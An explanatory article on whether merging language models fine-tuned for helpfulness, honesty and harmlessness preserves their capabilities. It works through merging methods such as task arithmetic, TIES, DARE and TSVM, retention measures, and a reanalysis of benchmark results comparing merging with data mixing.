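# Does merging models fine-tuned for different alignment objectives preserve their capabilities?

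## What does it mean to merge models without losing performance?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their learned numerical weights, usually without any further training. Developers of large language models use it to join models trained for different purposes, such as giving helpful answers, refusing dangerous requests, and solving mathematics problems. They hope to get a single model that keeps everything the originals learned without losing performance. Researchers have measured performance loss against at least four different standards, and whether merging succeeds depends a good deal on which one they use.

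### Weights, base models and preference training

A language model is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the function computes. A developer usually starts by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of chosen examples. The model from which fine-tuning starts is called the base model. It may be only pretrained, or it may already follow instructions. Each fine-tuned model that goes into a merge is called a component model.

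The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The alignment objective is the behaviour that the developer wants the training to produce, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.

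Developers often merge models instead of training one model for everything because the specialised models already exist. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, note that organisations often accumulate dozens of fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for particular domains and uses, and Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, say that modern language-model development produces thousands. Preference training for alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning each add more specialised models. Repeating all of that training on the combined data is expensive and hard to scale, as Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ResMerge*, and a developer who downloads someone else's model may not have its training data. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, worked with a small multiple-choice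 model that takes about five minutes to retrain, but still found that every variant built to fix one failure required another training run, another test of everything else and another file to keep.

### The simplest merge

The most basic way to merge is a weighted average. Take two components, A and B, with the same base model and therefore the same weights in the same arrangement. For every single weight, compute:

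merged weight = α × (weight in A) + (1 − α) × (weight in B)

The multipliers α and 1 − α are the merging coefficients. If a weight is 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, and α is 0.5, that weight is 0.20 in the merged model. When T models are merged with equal coefficients, each coefficient is 1/T. More elaborate methods trim or rescale the differences between each model's weights and the base model's before adding them up.

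A neural network passes its input through many layers of non-linear operations, so averaging the weights of two models does not necessarily average their behavior. The merged model could behave like neither of them. The fact that merging works as often as it does is an empirical finding that needs an explanation.

An ensemble, by contrast, keeps all the component models, runs each one on every input and averages their outputs. An ensemble of five models therefore needs all five in memory and five runs for each answer. Merging leaves only one model to store and run, which is the main practical distinction that *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, draws between the two methods.

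A mixture of experts also keeps its specialised parts, but inside one network. A small router selects which of several sub-networks, called experts, will process each word fragment, so different inputs pass through different weights. Mixtral, an open model that *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists among the common starting points for merging, has eight experts and uses two at a time. A plain average has no router, so the same weights process every input. If training for helpfulness pushed a weight up and training for harmlessness pushed it down, the merged model has only the compromise value and both behaviours may suffer, a loss that researchers call interference.

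### Where the "free lunch" comes from

The strongest wording of the claim comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, a paper from Alibaba that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Its subtitle is "Absorbing Abilities from Homologous Models as a Free Lunch", where homologous models are models fine-tuned from the same base. "Free" meant that merging needed no retraining and no graphics processors. Yu and colleagues also wrote that they could merge such models "without compromising their capabilities", using a method that randomly deletes most of the changes from fine-tuning and scales up the rest.

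The paper's own results are more mixed than that. It merges three components built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics and code. The introduction reports relative improvements over the corresponding component of 3.10% in instruction following, 3.18% in mathematics and 19.57% in code, but each figure comes from a different merge. The model that combined all three components improved at following instructions, but it scored 56.48% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, against 64.22% for the maths component alone. The paper studies skills taught by supervised fine-tuning and does not test whether honesty or harmlessness survives a merge, so citing it for alignment objectives is extrapolation.

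Developers have since made similar claims about products. In the technical report *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere describes merging separate expert models into one commercial model, under the heading "Expert performance is largely preserved". The average drop was 1.8%, and performance fell most on code. "Largely" describes that result fairly, but others can easily leave the word out when they repeat the claim.

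Surveys tend to include the strong claim, that merging preserves capabilities, in their definitions. Song and Zheng define merging as producing a single model that "inherits their respective capabilities", and Yang and colleagues describe the goal as a "universal model". *Will it Merge?* (2026) states the expectation that the merged model "should perform well on all tasks". These optimistic sentences mostly describe what merging is for. Yang and colleagues also warn that plain averaging often performs "unacceptably poor[ly]", and that the gap between merged models and separate experts widens as the number of tasks grows. Hitit and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that merged models can keep a significant part of their components' specialised performance but do not surpass it. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, which concerns adding mathematical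 skill to models that also handle images, has a title that poses the free lunch as a question.

### Four readings of "no performance loss"

Someone who says that a merge loses nothing may mean any of the following:

1. *The specialist reading.* The merged model matches each component on that component's own speciality.
2. *The mixed-data reading.* It matches a single model trained on the combined data of all the objectives, a procedure known as data mixing.
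3. *The base-model reading.* It keeps the general abilities that the base model had before any of the fine-tuning.
4. *The average reading.* Its average score over a set of tests does not fall.

Matching every specialist can be a harder or an easier standard than matching a model trained on all the data. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a mixture of data from five domains, and it scored below the relevant specialist on all eight of their benchmarks. A merge could have matched that model and still lost a great deal of each specialist's performance. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, joint training on all the data produced larger gains, on average, than the specialists had achieved separately, so a merge that equalled every specialist would still have been the worse choice for a developer able to train on everything. Which comparison matters depends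 on what the developer could have done instead, so doing worse than joint training matters little if the data are unavailable.

The base-model reading concerns abilities that none of the component models may have been fine-tuned for. Alignment training sometimes reduces a model's general capability, a loss known as the alignment tax, and merging can make that loss smaller or larger. This effect can be almost independent of how much of the specialists' gains the merge keeps. Khan and colleagues report two merges that kept fairly similar shares of those gains, 52% and 42%. Compared with their ordinary fine-tuned model, the first merge's general accuracy was 1.7 points higher and the second's was 9.0 points lower.

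The weakest reading requires only that the average score not fall below some reference point. Hitit and colleagues compare the average over sixteen benchmarks with both the base model and the best single component. That suits their question of whether merging a miscellaneous collection of models can produce a better general one, but it can't support a claim that every skill has survived. Cai and colleagues caution that a strong average can hide substantial losses in individual capabilities, as a small invented example shows.

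Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and then merges them. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Base model | Helpfulness component | Honesty component | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 50 | 80 | 50 | 77 |
| Honesty | 40 | 40 | 70 | 49 |
| Average | 45 | 60 | 60 | 63 |

The merged model's average is 63, higher than the base model's and either component's, so on the average reading the merge has lost nothing and even gained three points. But it fails badly on the specialist reading, because honesty has dropped from 70 to 49. The average doesn't reveal this loss because each component scores poorly outside its own speciality. A merged model that is passable at both specialities can therefore beat both components' averages, even when it has lost most of what one of them learned.

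### Measuring what survives

Retention is the merged model's score on a test divided by the score of the component trained for that test. In the example, retention is 77/80, or 96%, for helpfulness and 49/70, or 70%, for honesty, so the mean is about 83%. Worst-case retention is the lowest value across all the tests, here 70%. It is the most direct measure for the specialist reading because a single badly damaged skill lowers it. Cai and colleagues report both the mean and the minimum for this reason.

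Even 70% flatters this merge. The base model, which had no honesty training at all, already scores 40, and 40/70 is 57%. A "merge" that threw away both components and returned the base model would have a retention of 57% on honesty and about 63% on helpfulness. To remove that head start, one can measure the share of the component's gain that survives:

share of gain = (merged score − base score) / (component score − base score)

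For helpfulness this gives (77 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 90%, and for honesty (49 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 30%. So the merged model retains 70% of the honesty component's score but only 30% of the gain from honesty training.

| Measure | Helpfulness | Honesty | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 96% | 70% | 70% (worst-case retention) |
| Share of gain | 90% | 30% | 30% |

A share of 100% means the merged model scores the same as the component, zero means it scores no better than the base model, and a negative value means it scores worse than the base model. Khan and colleagues warn that the measure is unreliable when fine-tuning barely improved the component. If fine-tuning raised a score from 70 to 71 and the merged model scores 69, the share of gain is minus 100%, even though retention is 97% and the whole difference may be noise.

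Figures from different papers need careful comparison because their terms and reference points vary. Khan and colleagues use "retention" for the share of gain, and measure that gain from an ordinary fine-tuned model, not the original base. Bolton and colleagues measure gain from the score of the other models in the merge, which were not trained for the task. Sun and colleagues divide by the score of the component that is strongest on a capability, even if its developers trained it for something else. This choice can turn a gain into a loss. In the three-way merge by Yu and colleagues, the merged model scored 31.6% on the programming benchmark MBPP, which is 114% of the code component's 27.6% but only 93% of the instruction-following component's 34.0%.

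Some measures of "retention" are averages. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025), a study of models for finance, defines "Oracle Retention" as the sum of the merged model's scores divided by the sum of the best component scores. The invented merge would get 126/150, or 84%, which hides that one skill fared much worse than the other.

A ratio of scores also doesn't show whether the merged model answers the same questions correctly as the component did. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) therefore adds a stricter measure, the fraction of the component's correctly answered examples that the merged model also gets right. If each model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but only 65 of those questions are the same, retention is 100% and this fraction is 81%.

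For alignment objectives, the apparent loss also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If a harmlessness component refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the merged model refuses 96%, retention is about 98%, which looks like almost no loss. But the merged model complies with 4% of dangerous requests, up from the component's 2%, so the number of harmful answers has doubled.

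## How do merging methods combine weights, and why can this work?

Averaging the weights of two non-linear networks often works, and the usual explanation involves the loss, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit some data. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is its loss. Training ends in a low region of this landscape, called a basin. The average of two models is the halfway point on the straight line between them, and it works if the loss there is still low.

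### Why a shared base model helps

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them. Song and Zheng measure this with the loss barrier:

barrier = highest loss on the line between the models − the higher of the two models' own losses

A barrier at or near zero means that the models are connected. Models with the same base often meet this condition because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. In most of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that Yu and colleagues examined, the typical weight had changed by less than 0.002. Song and Zheng also give an upper limit on what averaging can cost:

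loss of the average − mean of the two losses ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

Here L limits how sharply the landscape can curve. Because the distance is squared, halving it cuts the maximum cost to a quarter.

In 2020 Neyshabur and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint stay in that checkpoint's basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) derives linear mode connectivity from this result, but only by assuming that the basin is roughly convex, so that a straight line between two points inside it stays inside. There is also evidence that fine-tuned models are not always linearly connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) notes that the earlier results came from image classification, and tests fine-tuned text models on three tasks. Within each task, models that generalised in the same way were connected,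 but barriers tended to separate them from models that generalised differently.

A merged model can have zero barrier and still lose much of what one component learned, because the formula compares it with the *worse* of the two components. Measured by score instead of loss, the invented merge of a helpfulness model and an honesty model has no barrier on honesty, because its score of 49 is higher than the helpfulness model's 40, yet it lost most of the gain from honesty training. Linear mode connectivity can explain why a merged model still functions, but it doesn't imply that the model keeps each component's speciality.

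### Why different starting points usually break the average

The hidden units in a layer of a network have no natural order. Swapping two units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function exactly the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the total for a network with several layers is the product of the counts for each layer.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained models can fail even if both compute the same function, because their units may be in different orders. Suppose the first unit of a layer in one model responds to questions about chemistry and the second to rude language, while the other model has these units in reverse order. Averaging the weights gives two units that each respond partly to both, so the merged model can no longer distinguish chemistry questions from rude language. Fine-tuning from a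 shared base avoids this problem because each unit already has a role when fine-tuning starts, and small changes mostly preserve it.

A developer can try to reorder the units of one model to match the other's before averaging. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists this alignment and a shared early stretch of training as the two settings in which researchers commonly observe linear mode connectivity, meaning that loss stays low along the straight line between the two models' weights. Without either, the average often has much higher loss than the original models. Low-loss paths between independently trained models can still exist, but they are generally curved, while the average lies on the straight line. Reordering isn't always enough. Song and Zheng note that the units' typical levels of activity can still differ between the two models, which can also create a loss barrier.

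### Weight averaging and task arithmetic

Weighted averaging first became popular for combining several fine-tuning runs on the *same* task, which is called a model soup. A uniform soup averages all the runs. A greedy soup starts with one model and adds another only if the new average does better on held-out validation data, which is used for neither training nor the final test. Merging models for alignment is harder because each model was trained for a different objective.

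Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the changes that fine-tuning made instead of the full weights. A component's task vector is its fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a merging coefficient λ, and adds the result to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector A + task vector B)

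With two components, λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. Task arithmetic also allows larger values and subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

They also found that task vectors for different tasks tend to be almost orthogonal, or at right angles. The largest exceptions were among similar tasks, such as reading digits. If two task vectors are exactly orthogonal, adding the second doesn't move the model forwards or backwards along the first. This suggests why addition might preserve both skills, although a non-linear network can still perform badly when the vectors are combined. In their image classifiers, mean retention was 98.9% for merges of two tasks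 and 91.2% for the best merge of all eight.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether these results occur because a network behaves almost linearly when its weights change only a little, so that adding two changes adds their effects. It replaced fine-tuned image models with linear approximations of themselves. The merged approximations were significantly less accurate than the ordinary merged models, so the non-linear part of the network must contribute to the ordinary models' accuracy. However, the merged approximations kept a larger share of the accuracy their components had before merging.

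### A merge by hand

Suppose that fine-tuning for helpfulness and for honesty changed five weights by the amounts below, in thousandths. The two task vectors have the same sign at every weight except weight 2. The last three columns show how far each method moves the weight from its base value. Task arithmetic and TIES, a method explained below, both use λ = 1.

| Weight | Helpfulness | Honesty | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
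|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +2 | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| 2 | +6 | −4 | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

If weight 2 is 0.100 in the base model, 0.106 in the helpfulness model and 0.096 in the honesty model, averaging gives 0.101, task arithmetic gives 0.102 and TIES gives 0.106.

Averaging includes every component's changes, but it weakens any change that mainly one component made. For example, honesty training moved weight 4 by −5, but the average moves it by only −3. The two changes to weight 2 nearly cancel.

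Task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps such one-sided changes at about full strength but overshoots where the components agree, moving weight 1 by +6, further than either component did. A smaller λ would fix the overshoot at weight 1 but also shrink the change at weight 4, so any single value of λ is a compromise between the two. Changing λ does not resolve the conflict at weight 2.

TIES tries to deal with both problems in three steps, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out as formulas:

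1. *Trim.* In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Keeping three out of five leaves (+4, +6, −3, 0, 0) for helpfulness and (+2, −4, 0, −5, 0) for honesty.
2. *Elect signs.* For each weight, add the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. At weight 2 the total is 6 − 4 = +2, so the elected sign is plus.
3. *Merge.* For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base weight.

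At weight 1, both entries are positive, so TIES takes their mean, +3. At weight 4, only the honesty entry remains after trimming, so TIES keeps its full value instead of averaging it with a near-zero value from the other model. Weight 5 returns to its base value, even though both models had increased it slightly.

At weight 2, sign election makes TIES keep the full helpfulness change and discard the honesty change. This leaves the merged weight 10 thousandths away from its value in the honesty model, compared with 5 thousandths under averaging. If that weight matters a great deal for honesty, TIES does more damage than averaging. Sign election treats a larger change as a more important one, which may not be true.

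### Dropping entries: DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is the method behind the "free lunch" paper by Yu and colleagues. It thins out each task vector before another method combines them:

1. Set each entry to zero at random with probability p, the drop rate.
2. Multiply every surviving entry by 1/(1 − p).

At a drop rate of 0.9, about one entry in ten survives and becomes ten times as large. This rescaling preserves each entry's average value, because at drop rate p an entry δ survives with probability 1 − p and then becomes δ/(1 − p). A layer's output sums many such contributions, so the random errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues tested this on WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, by measuring the cosine similarity between its internal activations before and after dropping entries, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With 90% of the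 entries dropped, the similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling and fell to about 0.68 without it.

Rescaling preserves each entry's expected value but increases its variance to δ² × p/(1 − p), which is 9δ² at a drop rate of 0.9 and 99δ² at 0.99. DARE therefore needs the original changes to be small. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is a version of Llama 2 with much additional training on code. When they calculated its task vector from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the changes were often larger than 0.01, and dropping 10% of them reduced the model's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 63.41% to zero.

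Yu and colleagues hoped that DARE would also reduce interference, because at a drop rate of 0.9 both components' entries for the same weight survive only 1% of the time. But when task arithmetic adds the thinned vectors, the expected sum is the same as without DARE, including every conflict. Their scores fit this calculation. Merging the instruction-following and mathematics models with DARE and task arithmetic gave 66.26% on GSM8K, the source of the 3.18% gain over the mathematics component, while task arithmetic without DARE gave 66.34%. TIES did far worse on this pair, at 15.77%, and adding DARE raised that to 36.16%. Yu and colleagues suspect that TIES did worse because its trimming step drops small entries without compensation, which can remove useful changes.

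DELLA also drops entries at random, but it ranks the entries in each layer by absolute value and gives the smaller ones higher drop rates. It then rescales each remaining entry according to its own drop rate. *DELLA-Merging* (Deep et al., 2024) reports that merging models for instruction following, mathematics and code with DELLA gave an average score 1.2 points higher than DARE's and 3.6 points higher than TIES's.

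Model Breadcrumbs removes the smallest entries in each layer and also the very largest, which it treats as outliers, as *No Task Left Behind* (2025) and *MergePrint* (2024) describe. It then adds what remains:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (masked task vector A + masked task vector B)

In the worked example, removing the largest entry and the two smallest from each vector leaves (+4, 0, −3, 0, 0) and (+2, −4, 0, 0, 0). Their sum at weight 2 is −4, so this method keeps the honesty change and discards the helpfulness change. TIES does the reverse, because the +6 that determined the sign under TIES is removed here as an outlier. Using only five numbers exaggerates the effect, but the two methods do make opposite assumptions about the largest changes.

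Developers can combine these steps. The merging appendix of the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes variants that keep TIES's sign election but replace its trimming with either DARE's random dropping or DELLA's.

### Calculating the coefficients: Model Stock, Fisher merging and RegMean

Model Stock calculates how far to move from the base towards the average, using the angle between the task vectors. For N components in which each pair of task vectors has cosine c:

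merged weights = t × average of the components + (1 − t) × base weights

t = N × c / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

The formula assumes that each task vector is a shared useful change plus independent noise. Vectors that point in similar directions indicate a strong shared change, so t is close to 1. For two vectors at 60 degrees, c is 0.5 and t is 0.67. The assumption suits repeated runs on one task much better than runs on different objectives. If the task vectors are nearly orthogonal, with c = 0.05, t falls to about 0.1 and the merged model is very close to the base model. Model Stock treats whatever the components don't share as noise, and for models trained on two different alignment objectives, that could be most of what they learned.

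Fisher merging estimates how much each individual weight matters to each component. It runs the component on examples of its task and measures how strongly small changes in a weight affect the probabilities of its outputs. This sensitivity is the weight's Fisher information, F. The full version would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is impossible at the scale of a language model, so in practice researchers use one value per weight:

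merged weight = (F_A × weight in A + F_B × weight in B) / (F_A + F_B)

Weight 2 is 0.106 in the helpfulness model and 0.096 in the honesty model. If the honesty model is four times as sensitive to this weight, Fisher merging gives (1 × 0.106 + 4 × 0.096)/5 = 0.098. The merged weight is below its base value, as in the honesty model, even though the helpfulness model changed it more. Fisher merging uses sensitivity information that TIES doesn't, but this requires data from both tasks.

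One value per weight ignores how weights work together. RegMean looks instead for the layer whose *outputs* best match each component's outputs on that component's own inputs. For a linear layer, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

merged W = (G_A + G_B)⁻¹ × (G_A × W_A + G_B × W_B)

W_A and W_B are the two components' weight matrices for the layer. G_A is XᵀX, where X contains the inputs that reach the layer when component A processes its examples, and G_B is computed the same way for B. If honesty examples hardly ever activate some input, the solution takes the weights attached to it from the helpfulness model. The owner of a component can also compute G and share it instead of the examples.

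### Singular-value methods

Most of the rules above treat each weight separately. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, argue that viewing a network as one long list of numbers misses the structure of its layers. The weights of a typical layer form a matrix, and so do the changes that fine-tuning made to them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes that matrix of changes as a sum of simple terms:

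change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a direction in the layer's input, u is a direction in its output, and σ is a strength. When an input points along v, the term adds σ times u to the output. A small share of the terms usually accounts for most of what fine-tuning achieved. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that shrinking the task vectors of T tasks by a factor of T retains 99% of the accuracy.

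Task singular vector merging, or TSVM, uses this structure as follows:

1. Decompose each component's change to the layer and keep only the strongest terms. The number kept is the rank.
2. Put the output directions of all the components side by side in one matrix U, the input directions in another matrix V, and the strengths on the diagonal of a third matrix S.
3. Orthogonalise U and V. To do this, compute the SVD of U, which is P × D × Qᵀ, and replace U with P × Qᵀ. Do the same for V.
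4. Multiply U × S × Vᵀ, scale the result by λ and add it to the base layer.

*ISO* (2026), which uses TSVM as a baseline, notes that weights that don't form a matrix, such as biases, typically get plain task arithmetic.

The third step is there because directions from different components may overlap. If the main input directions for helpfulness and honesty have a cosine of 0.6, an input along the helpfulness direction triggers the helpfulness change at full strength and the honesty change at 60%. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* argues more generally that tasks are independent when their singular vectors are orthogonal and interfere most when the vectors lie along the same line. A rule that compares individual entries can miss this overlap, because two matrices can respond to the same inputs even when none of their entries conflict in sign.

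Orthogonalising also alters the directions themselves. To bring these two to a right angle, TSVM rotates each by about 18 degrees, so the original helpfulness input triggers the helpfulness change at 95% strength and the honesty change at 32%. That is roughly half the earlier interference, and some remains because the inputs haven't moved. TSVM must first trim the task vectors to a low rank, because a layer with 1,000 input dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, and several full-rank task vectors would need more. *Model Merging* finds that the two steps together help more than the sum of their separate effects, and reports mean retention of up to 97%. Its breakdown for merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks is for a vision model.

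Several newer methods build on these steps. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) gives more weight to the important directions before orthogonalising, so that this step changes them less. RESM reweights singular components specifically for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### What needs tuning, and on which data

Even without any training, most merging methods leave the developer with settings to choose.

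| Method | Main settings | Task data needed for the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | One coefficient per component | None |
| Task arithmetic | λ | None |
| TIES | Share of entries kept, λ | None |
| DARE and DELLA | Drop rate or range of rates, λ | None |
| Model Breadcrumbs | Upper and lower cut-offs, λ | None |
| Model Stock | None, since the angles determine t | None |
| Fisher merging | Scaling of each model, number of examples | Examples for each component |
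| RegMean | Scaling of the off-diagonal entries of G, number of examples | Inputs for each component |
| TSVM | Rank, λ | None |

The right settings depend on the models, so developers usually try several and keep the best. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ on held-out validation sets and reported results on separate test data. Doing the same for alignment requires validation examples for every objective, even if the merging formula uses no data.

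If the developer uses the test questions to choose the settings, the reported score will be too high, because the best-scoring setting won partly by luck. For their smaller text models, Yu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings for TIES (six values of λ and three trimming levels) and set aside part of the training data for validation. For the Llama 2 merges, they also selected λ and the trimming level from a range, but they name no separate validation set.

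On a 500-question test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 18 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about four points more accurate than it really was. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Even so, differences of one or two points between merging methods are hard to interpret without separate validation data.

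The score used for tuning matters too. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* follows common practice in optimising one shared coefficient for all tasks. If a developer picks the coefficient with the highest average score, the merged model can lose harmlessness in exchange for helpfulness. Maximising retention on the worst-retained objective would avoid rewarding that trade, but the choice would then depend on the noisiest and hardest-to-measure objective.

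## Do merged helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness models match training on mixed data?

In the most direct experiment, the best merged models beat the best models trained on mixed data on an overall score. For one of the two model families, most of the improvement comes from a single test of how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. For the other family, every merge scored lower on honesty than the base model.

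### How the experiment worked

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with data mixing for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. (Jinluan Yang, who led this study, is not the Yang who led the 2024 survey of merging.) They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. From each, they trained five components with DPO, using ten preference datasets grouped by what the annotators had judged.

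| Component | Training data |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca, Distilabel-Capybara |
| Honesty | Truthy-DPO, GRATH |
| Harmlessness | UltraSafety |
| Helpfulness and honesty | UltraFeedback |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF, Nectar |

The researchers built the mixed training sets in three ways. The heuristic method fixed the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data, usually at 1 to 10. The ArmoRM method selected examples using a reward model that scores answers on several qualities. The Hummer method used GPT-4's judgements to measure how much the datasets conflict, and the researchers kept that conflict below 20%.

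They compared these with twelve merging methods that need no further training: plain averaging, Rewarded Soup (a weighted average designed to trade off objectives), Model Stock, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, DELLA, Model Breadcrumbs, versions of the last three with TIES's sign election, and TSVM.

The benchmarks behind each objective matter a great deal for reading the results:

- *Helpfulness* is the average of eight tests: MATH and GSM8K for mathematics, two ARC sets for school science, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, MBPP-Plus and HumanEval-Plus for programming, and MT-Bench for conversation.
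- *Honesty* is HaluEval-Wild alone. GPT-4 checks the model's answers to 500 prompts for made-up information, and the score is the percentage without any.
- *Harmlessness* is the average of Salad-Bench, the percentage of safe replies to 1,817 prompts, and OR-Bench, the percentage of 1,319 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model answers. OR-Bench therefore measures over-refusal, with a higher score meaning less of it.

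"Helpfulness" here is close to general capability. MT-Bench, the only conversational test, has little effect on the helpfulness average, which combines its 1-to-10 scores with percentages. A one-point gain on MT-Bench raises the average by only 0.125.

For each objective, they calculated the percentage change from the base model's average, then took the mean of the three changes:

overall gain = (helpfulness change + honesty change + harmlessness change) / 3

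### RESM: reweighting the components

Yang and colleagues also proposed a thirteenth method, RESM (Reweighting Enhanced task Singular Merging). It extends TSVM by reweighting the strengths of each component's singular directions and letting the number of directions kept vary by layer.

The weight depends on outliers, meaning unusually large changes:

1. In each row of a component's change matrix, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the absolute changes.
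2. Keep only the entries larger than μ + 3σ, and add up their absolute values across the layer.
3. Divide this total by the sum of the totals for all the components. The result is α, and RESM multiplies the component's strengths by it.

If one component's outliers add up to 3 and another's add up to 1, their α values are 0.75 and 0.25. The rationale for this step is unclear. The formula gives more weight to components with larger outliers, but the paper's appendix describes them as getting less.

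For the number of directions k in a layer of width d, RESM uses

k = d × (0.2 + 0.6 × Ω)

where Ω is the fraction of entries that fine-tuning changed by less than 0.1. A layer can keep between 20% and 80% of its directions. The idea is that a layer where training concentrated its changes in a few places needs more directions to describe them than a layer with evenly spread changes, where low-ranked directions are mostly noise.

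If the default threshold of 0.1 is taken literally, this step is much less adaptive than its description suggests. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by far less than 0.1, and the DPO training here used very low learning rates, so almost every entry would count as small and every layer would keep about 80% of its directions.

The outlier weights and the layer-wise rank both helped in the tests. On Llama-3, the full RESM method gained 14.97% overall, compared with 13.60% without the outlier weights, 13.71% without the layer-wise rank, and 13.00% for TSVM.

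A test with 3, 6, 9 and 12 merged models motivated outlier weighting. Yang and colleagues trained one to four models per objective with different settings, then merged them with TSVM before and after masking outliers. Masking helped more as the number of models grew. They interpret this as a build-up of noise from the preference data. But the extra models repeated the same three objectives, so the test can't show whether merging works for twelve different objectives.

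### Most of the Llama-3 gain is less over-refusal

The table gives the published results for Llama-3. In the row for separate components, the helpfulness score comes from the helpfulness component, the honesty score from the honesty component, and the scores on the last two tests from the harmlessness component.

| Llama-3 model | Overall gain | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
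| Base model | – | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Separate components | – | 59.64 | 54.67 | 92.36 | 27.92 |
| Hummer (best data mixing) | 10.16% | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Plain averaging | 7.39% | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 |
| DELLA-TIES | 11.10% | 57.99 | 54.00 | 87.95 | 70.02 |
| TSVM | 13.00% | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 |
| RESM | 14.97% | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |

RESM's 14.97% average gain is the mean of a 1.41% gain in helpfulness, an 8.79% gain in honesty and a 34.72% gain in harmlessness. The harmlessness gain comes entirely from OR-Bench, where the score rose from 26.97 to 69.27. On Salad-Bench, 10.1% of RESM's replies were unsafe, slightly more than the base model's 8.8%. The figure for Hummer's model was 7.9%.

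Less over-refusal is an improvement, since the base model refused almost three-quarters of these harmless prompts. But the harmlessness score averages the two tests, so it can rise even when a model gives more dangerous answers. A model that answered every OR-Bench prompt and gave safe replies to only 70% of Salad-Bench would score 85, well above RESM's 79.6.

If harmlessness were measured by Salad-Bench alone, the overall gain would shrink to 2.9% for RESM, 2.5% for Hummer and 1.3% for TSVM, and DELLA-TIES would fall 1.3% below the base model. Plain averaging, which looks mediocre in the published ranking, would beat all four with a gain of 3.3%, mainly because of its honesty score. That score is uncertain too, with a standard error of about 2.2 points on 500 prompts. Plain averaging beat Hummer on honesty by 2.2 points, and RESM beat it by 2.6.

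The same caution applies to RESM's lead over TSVM. Honesty accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference in their overall gains, and the two-point gap on the honesty test amounts to ten prompts.

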